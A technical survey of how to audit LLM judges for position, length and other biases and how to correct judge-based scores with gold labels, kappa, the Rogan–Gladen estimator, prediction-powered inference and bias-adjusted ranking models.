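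Repeating a test can't detect a judge's bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in two judges. They tested 21 general-purpose models from nine providers, none of them fine-tuned judges, on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, with about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs. For most of the judges, they repeated the MT-Bench and JudgeBench tests three to five times and scored the agreement between runs, with 1 as perfect. Qwen3 8B (0.992) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988) had the highest scores on MT-Bench, but they also had the strongest position bias of all 21 models.

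### Swapping the order

To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and calculated how far the first position's share of wins was from 0.5. The difference was 0.192 for Qwen3 8B, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A judge's average position bias can be close to zero even if many of its verdicts change when the answers are swapped. GPT-5.4-mini's was only 0.013, yet 13.7% of its MT-Bench verdicts changed. Changes towards the first and second positions presumably cancelled out, and some were probably ordinary variation between runs. An audit should therefore report the share of changed verdicts as well as the average bias.

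Two different answers of similar quality are a harder test of position bias than two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. Different answers are also closer to what a judge sees when it compares real candidates. Soumik found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but each test pair contained two identical answers.

Judges that check answers against a list of rules should also be tested on a sample of answers with one rule at a time, and the results compared with their verdicts on the full list. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) describes an AI answer that called melatonin generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the answer against a rule on regulated advice, but found none when it checked the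 same answer against OpenAI's full Model Spec, which includes that rule. Judges were almost always more lenient with the longer list, and every model tested became more inconsistent as the number of rules grew. Repeating the input or swapping two answers wouldn't reveal this inconsistency.

### Changing one feature at a time

To detect a judge's preference for long or well-formatted answers, an auditor needs controlled pairs, in which one feature changes and the content stays the same. JudgeBiasBench, the test set in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, applies this method to 12 biases. Seven concern the answer's surface: length, citations, attractive formatting, confident wording, agreement with the user, emotional tone and specific-looking detail. Two concern the surrounding text: a claim that most people prefer one answer, and a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between the two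 answers. The other three are position, gender and race.

The researchers started with 500 pairs of answers for each bias, all with human preference labels. For the surface features, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the answers to remove the feature from the better one and add it to the worse one. For gender and race, the researchers added an identity statement, such as "I am a woman", before the better answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged all the altered pairs again, and the researchers dropped any pair where it no longer agreed with the human label. Two people checked 100 of the remaining rewritten pairs and found that the feature was present in 95% and the better answer was still better in 97%.

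A judge's susceptibility is the share of its correct verdicts that the change turns into errors:

susceptibility = verdicts right before the change and wrong after it / verdicts right before the change

The table shows results for some of the 18 judges. The last column subtracts the verdicts that went from wrong to right, which the susceptibility score doesn't count. The reward models' figures cover only nine biases, because the tests of position and surrounding text need a judge that takes both answers as input.

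| Judge | Type | Accuracy before the change | Susceptibility | Net loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 83.9% | 10.2% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 83.4% | 11.8% | 4.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Prompted | 75.8% | 22.2% | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Prompted | 69.1% | 35.2% | 21.5 |
| Selene 1 Mini 8B | Fine-tuned | 75.2% | 23.9% | 14.4 |
| JudgeLM 7B | Fine-tuned | 53.4% | 31.6% | 10.7 |
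| Auto-J 13B | Fine-tuned | 65.6% | 38.5% | 21.0 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Fine-tuned | 66.1% | 42.4% | 20.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | Reward model | 83.0% | 11.4% | 1.5 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Llama 8B) | Reward model | 79.8% | 20.6% | 9.0 |

The susceptibility score overstates the bias of the best judges, because any judge whose verdicts vary a little will score above zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts but gained 291, so most of its changes didn't consistently favour the added feature.

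Auto-J and Prometheus clearly favoured the added features, and all four fine-tuned judges were more susceptible than Qwen3 8B, though Selene only slightly. Their older base models may explain this difference as much as their judge training does. The two Skywork reward models are the same size and are both based on Llama 3.1, but the newer one was about half as susceptible, which the researchers attribute to its larger and cleaner set of preferences.

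In the identity tests, a statement about race made the seven reward models reverse 18–55% of their correct verdicts, and a statement about gender made them reverse 15–35%. But a judge might reasonably mark down an answer that opens with an irrelevant remark, so a neutral remark, such as one about the weather, would be a useful control.

These tests can find only the biases their designers thought of. JudgeBiasBench also puts most surface features on the worse answer, so a judge that unfairly penalised formatting would score very well. An audit should put the feature being tested on the better answer in half the pairs.

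### Comparing verdicts with gold labels

Gold labels show whether the judge is right, but the usual summary, the percentage of verdicts that match, can be misleading. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are valid and a judge passes all of them. It agrees with the gold labels 90% of the time without having detected a single bad answer. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

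Chance agreement is what two raters would reach if they kept their overall pass rates but gave their verdicts at random. Here it is 0.90 × 1.00 for passes plus 0.10 × 0 for fails, or 0.90. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 0.

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, reports that the 14 models tested recognised valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. If 90% of the feedback were valid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would have 89% agreement and a kappa of 0.25. If 99% were valid, the same judge would have 95% agreement and a kappa of only 0.08. Kappas from test sets with different mixes of answers therefore aren't comparable, and an audit should also report the two rates separately.

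On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge that Norman and colleagues tested. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Chance agreement, which they give as the cause, can't fully explain the gap on MT-Bench. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48.

The rest of the gap, roughly half of it, probably comes from ties. Norman and colleagues' raw agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, but their kappa apparently includes them. Soumik counted ties and found that GPT-4o agreed with people on 65% of a sample of MT-Bench comparisons, compared with 83% in Norman and colleagues' figures. Agreement of 65% gives a kappa of about 0.48, close to the 0.45 that Norman and colleagues report for GPT-4o.

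The best judge on one benchmark may be mediocre on another. Norman and colleagues report in their abstract that judges moved by up to 14 places between benchmarks, though their table shows a drop of 15 for Llama 3.3 70B. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th on MT-Bench to 5th on JudgeBench, and 11 of the 21 judges moved by at least four places. Some of this movement is noise, since neighbouring judges' kappas on MT-Bench differ by less than a point on average, while the sampling error on each is about 1.5 points. But MT-Bench also measures human preference, while JudgeBench measures correctness, so a team should test judges against the kind of label that fits its decision.

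For model selection, the most important step is to calculate the judge's error rates separately for each candidate. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 20% of model A's wrong answers and 30% of model B's, which was enough to put the worse model ahead. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the team would need about 290 wrong answers from each model. Since roughly a third of the models' answers are wrong, that means 850 to 970 gold labels per model, which would cost around $7,600 at Feng and colleagues' estimate of about $4 per human verdict. With only 100 labels per model, the difference would be about the size of the sampling error, and the audit would probably miss it.

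This comparison depends on the gold labels. If the human labellers also prefer B's style, the audit will treat the judge's bias as accuracy.

### Retesting

An audit's results apply only to the version of the judge and the set of candidates tested. Norman and colleagues collected their results over five weeks in March and April 2026 and warn that providers sometimes change hosted models without announcing it. Yang and colleagues' comparison of successive judges suggests that changing versions can alter the verdicts even when accuracy stays the same.

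A team can detect changes in a judge with little effort by rerunning it on a small fixed set of answers. Suppose two runs of the same judge normally disagree on about 15 of 500 answers. If a later run disagrees with an earlier one on 40, the judge has probably changed, and the team should repeat the full audit. The fixed set can't show how the judge handles a new candidate's answers, so each new candidate needs its own gold labels. The team should also keep some labelled answers out of all prompt tuning, or the tuning will gradually fit the judge to the audit answers.

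### Reducing the biases an audit finds

A team can try to reduce a judge's bias by changing its prompt or combining its verdicts differently. Soumik compared nine such methods on five prompted judges. The table shows agreement with the gold labels for the plain prompt and three of the alternatives. "Both orders" runs each comparison twice, once in each order, and records a tie if the verdicts differ. "Combined" does the same with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria.

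| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Both orders | Reasoning first | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Both orders | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
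| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

The combined method with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the best result on MT-Bench and cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Only three of the 20 improvements tested on that benchmark remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests: the combined method with Claude, the combined method with Flash, and having Claude reason first.

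Judging each pair in both orders lowered every judge's agreement on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Recording a tie is always wrong on LLMBar because one answer is always better, whereas people often called ties on MT-Bench. Having the judge reason before giving its verdict never lowered agreement on either benchmark, so it is the safest default of the three.

Better agreement doesn't necessarily mean less bias. The combined method raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but Claude's preference for markdown over plain text rose from 0.68 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 means always choosing markdown. Reasoning alone reduced that preference to 0.49. A team that looked only at agreement would choose the combined method and keep the bias.

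When judges are too lenient, a stricter voting rule can help. AICET found that majority voting among its 14 judges lowered the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, while rejecting any item that at least four judges rejected lowered it to 2.8%. The right threshold depends on how lenient the judges are, so each team would have to set its own using gold labels.

Retraining is another option. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, GPT-4o wrote plausible but wrong answers that displayed one of the tested features, and the researchers added these to ordinary preference data as losing answers. They also changed other pairs' order or surrounding text. Judges that write verdicts learned from a few worked examples and then from GRPO. Reward models learned to score the good answer above all the bad ones at once:

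L = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the good answer's score, the sum runs over the bad answers' scores s⁻, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. The table compares this with training on ordinary preferences.

| Judge | Susceptibility: ordinary training | Susceptibility: with biased examples | JudgeBench: ordinary training | JudgeBench: with biased examples |
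|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, writes verdicts | 20.7% | 10.8% | 53.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reward model | 33.3% | 12.2% | 60.9% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | 31.2% | 9.3% | 60.6% | 56.6% |

Susceptibility fell by half or more, but JudgeBench scores also fell by about 3 to 4 points. On the style-focused RM-Bench, the reward models improved slightly, while the verdict-writing judge got slightly worse. The examples mattered more than the new loss. For the Qwen reward model, adding the examples alone cut susceptibility to 14.4%, while the new loss alone cut it only to 30.4%.

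These results may partly reflect overcorrection. The training and the test cover the same biases, and in both, the surface features appear on the worse answer, so a judge can do well by treating those features as signs of a bad answer. After training, all three judges were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals. Learning this shortcut would produce such a gap, but so could the filter, if it kept altered pairs in which the better answer was unusually clear. The paper doesn't test the judges on good answers with the same features, so it can't rule out overcorrection.

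If a bias remains after these changes, a team can still estimate its size from gold labels and correct the scores.

### Official guidance and who does the auditing

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a three-part method that Google set out in October 2026. Under this method, teams check whether a judge scores the same output consistently, compare its verdicts with experts' using a chance-corrected measure, and use several judges. The last part includes giving each criterion its own judge and comparing at least two models on the same outputs.

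Google suggests that agreement between models can help teams spot worsening evaluations without immediate human review. This works if one model changes and the other doesn't, but two judges with the same bias will keep agreeing. The method, as Lagonsin describes it, also doesn't compare error rates between candidates, so a judge could pass all three parts and still favour one candidate.

*Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, a guide from Google's Chrome for Developers, recommends pass-or-fail labels over numeric scores because models and people tend to cluster scores in the middle or inflate them. Pass-or-fail labels also simplify an audit, because each candidate has only two error rates to measure.

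The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, proposes a statistical framework in *Skewed Score*. It uses Bayesian generalised linear models, which estimate several influences on a score at the same time. A simple model of this type for pass-or-fail grading would be

log-odds of a pass = candidate's quality + judge's leniency + judge's extra leniency towards that candidate + c × length

If the judges include human graders, the third term shows how much more a model judge favours a candidate than people do. This is the bias that matters most for model selection. The Bayesian method gives a range of plausible values for each term, so a team with few human labels would see a wide range instead of a falsely precise estimate. Like the other tests, the statistical model can only account for features that someone has measured and included.

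Teams that use a judge often audit it themselves, with their own data. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes an audit at MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers and students. Its 21 judges flagged so many acceptable outputs that only 0.6% of flags were correct. The company softened the grading criteria, chose a suitable model for each judge, and flagged an output only when it failed every repeated run. After these changes, about half of the flags were correct.

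Making judges more lenient can also make them miss real failures. MagicSchool checked for this with a synthetic set of egregious failures, and all 21 judges still caught every one. But this test couldn't measure how many milder failures the more lenient criteria let through.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organisation RAND for testing judges. But none of the three approaches, Google's method, the AI Security Institute's framework and RAND's tool, obliges a company to audit its judges or publish the results.

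A company that reports its own model's scores benefits from a judge that favours that model. Publishing every verdict along with the answers would let outsiders check much of the work without paying to run the judge again. Soumik has released the individual verdicts from the comparison above, and Norman and colleagues plan to release theirs. Outsiders would still need their own gold labels for the candidates' answers, and those labels are the most expensive part of an audit.

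## Correcting judge scores with human labels and statistical models

A team can use the error rates measured in an audit to correct a judge's scores. Another approach adds a term for each known bias, such as a preference for long answers, to the formula that ranks the models. This needs no gold labels, but it assumes something about the answers that the judge's verdicts can't confirm.

### Working backwards from the error rates

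Sensitivity is the share of right answers that a judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a team has measured both, it can recover the true share of right answers:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

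In the earlier example, model A is right 70% of the time and model B 66%, but the judge scores them at 69.0% and 69.6%. It accepts 90% of both models' right answers, and rejects 80% of A's wrong answers but only 70% of B's. Correcting B's score with the judge's rates for B gives 0.396 / 0.6 = 66%. Using the rates for A instead gives 0.496 / 0.7 = 70.9%. A's corrected score is 70%, so B would still be wrongly ahead, by 0.9 points instead of 0.6.

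Using the same error rates for every candidate can never correct a ranking, because the formula still gives a higher corrected score to the candidate with the higher raw score. The team has to measure the rates separately for each candidate, even when the judge's overall agreement with the gold labels is high. As Dorner, Nastl and Hardt point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, a judge that agrees with the gold labels on 95% of each model's answers could overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5, so its raw scores could misorder two models almost 10 points apart.

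The measured rates are themselves uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for the corrected score that includes this uncertainty. With n judged answers, and gold labels for m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term. The denominator matters a lot for weak judges. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, it is 0.64, and if both are 0.6, it is 0.04, so the same uncertainty in the top line produces 16 times the variance.

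Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a judge's scores gives a more precise estimate than ignoring the judge and averaging the gold labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case of a model that is right half the time. At 90%, the correction is better for models that are right between 17% and 83% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

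They also checked the intervals on six older models in Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random tenth of the human votes as gold labels. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide to separate models with similar win rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

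Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same data more efficiently. It doesn't estimate the two error rates. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on a small labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on a large unlabelled one:

estimate = judge's average on the large sample − (judge's average − human average on the labelled sample)

Suppose the judge accepts 69.6% of 10,000 answers from model B. On 300 other answers, it accepts 69.0% and people accept 65.3%. The judge's acceptance rate is 3.7 points too high on the labelled sample, so subtracting 3.7 points from 69.6% gives a corrected estimate of 65.9% for B.

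If the judge is poor, subtracting its error adds more noise than its verdicts remove. A tuned version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large sample − judge's average on the labelled sample)

At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and at λ = 1 the result is ordinary PPI. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the gold labels, and is about 0.64 for model B. With the best λ and a large enough labelled sample, the estimate is never less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

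The table's values for models A and B come from the standard variance formulas, assuming random, independent gold labels and an unlimited supply of judge verdicts. The last column shows how many labels per model are needed for an 80% chance of detecting A's 4-point lead.

| Method | 95% interval for B with 300 gold labels | Gold labels needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.4 points | 2,100 |
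| Error-rate correction | ±6.8 points | 2,900 |
| PPI | ±4.6 points | 1,500 |
| Tuned PPI | ±4.2 points | 1,200 |

Although the judge is right about 85% of the time here, the error-rate correction does worse than ignoring the judge. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with large samples, ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI) is more precise than the error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect, and that for right-or-wrong labels, no standard method beats tuned PPI.

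The methods were also tested on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. A random tenth of the votes served as gold labels. The 90% intervals for the win rates were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the error-rate correction, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with tuned PPI. Some of the judges' uncorrected win rates were so biased that the intervals around them never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits.

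Tuned PPI is clearly the best of the three, but each comparison had only 41 to 49 gold labels. For a plain average of that many votes, the usual formula gives an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges' verdicts don't seem to have helped. The judges were weak on this task. On Claude's comparisons with Qwen3-235B, each judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.14, where guessing would give 1.

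Reusing gold labels from another model can bias PPI even when the judge's error rates haven't changed, a problem the error-rate correction doesn't have. Suppose a team reuses labels from an earlier checkpoint of B that was right only 50% of the time. With the same error rates, the judge would have scored that checkpoint at 60%, which is 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from B's current 69.6% gives 59.6% instead of 66%, while the error-rate correction still gives 66%. Lee and colleagues chose the error-rate correction for this reason, although it is less precise. Reusing labels is safe with their method only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and with PPI only if its average error stays the same. Collecting new gold labels for each candidate removes the need for either assumption.

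Most versions of PPI assume that earlier results don't influence which pairs of models people compare next. That assumption fails when the people running a leaderboard save effort by picking pairs whose order is still unclear. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings built this way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate itself, with a version for judges whose reliability differs between groups of answers.

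### A correction that made the ranking worse

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that shared error rates can fail badly on real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The answer key gave the true scores. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

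| Method | Maths (true lead +0.3) | Biology (true lead +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Error-rate correction, shared rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the raw scores ranked the wrong model first, and the correction with shared rates more than doubled the error. The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma 3's answers, where its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09, compared with 1.38 on Qwen's. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval covers almost any outcome. The results were similar with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, which is a little surprising, since it underrated the model from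 its own family.

In biology, tuned PPI found the right winner but overstated the lead, and three of the four intervals Fiedler calculated with it lie entirely above the true value. PPI isn't biased when the labelled answers are a random sample, so an unlucky draw of labelled questions may explain the overestimates. If both judges used the same labelled questions, that draw would have affected all four results.

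The maths result is more worrying for everyday use because a reasonable check gave no warning. Fiedler recommends comparing sensitivity + specificity − 1 between the candidates before sharing error rates between them. In maths, the interval for that difference included zero for both judges, yet sharing the rates still produced a confident lead for Qwen, although the models were practically tied. Fiedler uses the check only to rule out shared rates, not to justify them.

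### The limit on how much a judge can save

With unlimited judge verdicts, tuned PPI needs only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the gold labels needed to reach the same precision without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the gold labels. The fraction is 52% for model A and 62% for model B. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that no unbiased method can do better if it treats the questions as a random sample and gets only right-or-wrong verdicts from the judge.

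Their main result concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the new model is right, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Using the judge can therefore reduce the number of gold labels needed by at most half.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a candidate gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge makes 100 mistakes in marking them, so it agrees with the gold labels 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and the team needs 44% fewer gold labels. If the judge instead accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, ρ² is 0.20 and the team needs only 20% fewer. A judge that accepts every answer also makes 100 mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

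Uncorrected scores from a weak judge can also reverse a ranking. For example, a judge might answer 80% of the yes-or-no questions on a test correctly. Model X answers those questions and another 5% of the test correctly, for a true accuracy of 85%, while model Y answers another 10% correctly, for 90%. If the judge's answers serve as the key, X scores 95% and Y scores 90%, because the key marks a model wrong wherever the model is right and the judge is not. Gold labels can correct this, but when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, evaluators still need at least half as many labels as they would without a judge.

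In the researchers' tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, a judge could have reduced the number of labels needed by more than half only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The reduction was often much smaller. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, it came close to half for some models but never exceeded it.

This limit applies when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Larger savings may be possible where answers are easy to check, or where there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. These are the best conditions for a fine-tuned judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, the limit rises from half the labels to three quarters. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts also helps. With probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the saving exceeded half when evaluating Llama 3 70B, a slightly weaker model, but stayed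 below half for the stronger Claude 3.5.

### Taking length out of a win rate

A correction with gold labels covers every error the judge makes, including ones that nobody has noticed. A bias term covers only the feature that someone has put into the formula, but it can work on verdicts that already exist. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, built the best-known example. Their regression predicts the judge's verdicts on AlpacaEval from three things:

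log-odds of a win = model's strength relative to the baseline + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + effect of the prompt's difficulty

The baseline is the model that every candidate is compared with. The tanh function levels off, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, extra length hardly matters. The researchers estimate φ separately for each model, then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

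The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to game. When the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9%, and when they told it to give as much detail as possible, the rate was 64.3%. The corrected rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. On the leaderboard, the correction raised Claude 3 Opus, which writes fairly short answers, from 29.0% to 40.4% and lowered a Mistral-based model with answers nearly twice as long from 34.9% to 30.0%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, but that comparison covers 38 models, and the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

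Corrected win rates remain somewhat sensitive to length. An older GPT-4's corrected rate ranged from 21.6% to 33.8% depending on the instruction, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that length instructions moved one Llama 3 8B model's corrected rate between 23% and 29%.

The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most answers to a few characters and keep only the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers produced a corrected win rate of 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. A penalty on large values of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

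The regression can estimate φ because the same model writes answers of different lengths to different prompts. This assumes that the model's longer answers aren't also better. If they are longer because they contain more useful content, the correction removes some of the score they deserved.

### Several bias terms at once

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, extend the Bradley–Terry model to cover several biases:

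log-odds that A beats B = (θ_A − θ_B) + γ + (λ_A − λ_B) + β × length difference

Here θ is a model's ability, γ is the advantage of being shown first, λ is the judge's affinity for a model, and β is the effect of length. They fitted this statistical model to MT-Bench comparisons and single-answer scores from GPT-4. The last column converts each estimate into the chance of beating an otherwise equal answer.

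| Bias | Estimate (log-odds) | 95% interval | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown first | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 | 46% |
| Longer by one standard deviation | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 | 54% |
| Same family as the judge | +0.411 | not given | 60% |

Only the length effect is well supported. The interval for position includes zero, although the paper says the estimate confirms a preference for the second answer. The family effect is the largest of the three, but the paper gives no interval for it, so readers can't tell how much of it is noise.

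The direction of the family correction is also unclear. If GPT-4 favours models from its own developer, removing the bias should lower their ability estimates. But according to the paper's figure caption, models affiliated with a provider receive the largest upward corrections. The caption could be wrong, or the corrections for position and length could outweigh the one for family. Anyone using the corrected ranking would need to find out which.

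The corrected ranking differs from the ordinary one on about one pair of models in ten (τ = 0.80). Katoch and colleagues don't compare either ranking with human votes, so their MT-Bench results show that the correction changes the ranking but not that the new ranking is better. In their simulations, where the true abilities were known, the corrected model recovered the order from fewer comparisons.

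### Why comparisons can't separate quality from length

Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that some of these bias terms can't be estimated from comparisons at all. Their proof covers any feature that is fixed for each item in the ranking, such as the length of a single answer. As before, q is an item's quality, x its length and c the judge's preference for length:

log-odds that A beats B = (q_A − q_B) + c(x_A − x_B)

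Now pick any number δ, add δx to each item's quality, and lower c by δ. The log-odds become

(q_A − q_B) + δ(x_A − x_B) + (c − δ)(x_A − x_B) = (q_A − q_B) + c(x_A − x_B)

A judge's verdicts fit equally well however its preference is divided between real quality and bias. Suppose a judge prefers an elaborate answer to a plain one by 0.5 in log-odds. The elaborate answer may be better by 0.5, or it may be worse by 0.48 if the judge has a bias of 0.98 toward elaboration. More comparisons between fixed answers can't show which is true. Position bias doesn't have this problem, because the judge can see the same two answers in both orders.

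The researchers confirmed the result on 48 sets of real verdicts from four judges. The largest set contained 6,320 comparisons. They moved c by up to 1 in either direction, refitted the qualities each time, and measured how much worse the model fitted the data. The fit worsened by 0.0000 in all 48 sets, and increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold made no difference.

Software that fits such a model still outputs a value for c, but that value comes from the prior, the starting assumption that keeps the estimates from becoming too large. Under this prior, any part of the judge's apparent preferences that correlates with length counts as bias, which amounts to assuming that length and true quality are unrelated.

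The same argument applies to family affinity in Katoch and colleagues' model. If GPT-4 is the only judge, belonging to its family is a fixed feature of each candidate, and comparisons can't distinguish a favoured model from a better one. Using judges from several families could separate the two effects, because each candidate would be related to only some of the judges. The paper reports variation across judges, so there may have been more than one, but it describes the data as judged by GPT-4. The exact result doesn't apply to AlpacaEval's length correction, because each model's answers vary in length, but the correction relies on a similar assumption.

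Whether the correction helps therefore depends on the data. In Xu, Zeng and colleagues' test sets, where elaboration was unrelated to quality, five biased judges found 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers with the correction. On LLMBar's Neighbor set, where the longer answer is usually worse, a correction for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the gold labels from 58% to 86%. On the natural pairs, where length is a fair guide to quality, agreement barely changed, going from 94% to 93%. The LLMBar correction was fitted with gold labels, so it shows what is possible when a team has such labels.

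The correction made results worse where longer answers tended to be better. On SummEval's news summaries, the share of the best summaries identified fell from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, a set of ranked chatbot answers, it fell from 58% to 52%, though GPT-4 supplied the rankings and may simply favor detailed answers. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between length and quality passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

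A team with no gold labels can at least check how much its ranking depends on such assumptions. Vossler and colleagues express their assumptions about the judge's error rates as priors, then vary the priors to see which parts of the ranking stay the same. On some benchmarks, their uncertainty ranges were about 30% more likely to contain the true value than those of existing methods.

### Two ways to find out

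Controlled pairs, which have the same content at two lengths, are one way to measure the length preference. Xu, Zeng and colleagues built sets of answers this way and treated both versions of each answer as equal in quality. Moving c away from its best value then lowered the log-likelihood by up to 10.8 with 8 pieces of content and up to 172.7 with 40. With 40 pieces, the drop was zero when every version had its own quality.

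This requires control over how the answers are written, so a team comparing finished answers from different models would have to rewrite them without changing their content.

The other way is to use a small set of trusted labels to decide whether to correct at all. The researchers rank the answers with and without the correction, and apply it only if the corrected ranking agrees with the labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. They tested this rule with five judges and 60 sets of answers, redrawing the labels 100 times for each set. The rule led to a harmful correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions with 5 labels, and in none with 10 or more. Because there were only 60 separate sets, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 6% of sets.

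The rule is much better at avoiding harmful corrections than at applying helpful ones. When the correction would have helped, the rule turned it on 22% of the time with 5 labels and 59% of the time with 40. With 40 labels, the judges found on average 76% of the best answers using the rule, compared with 85% with the correction always on.

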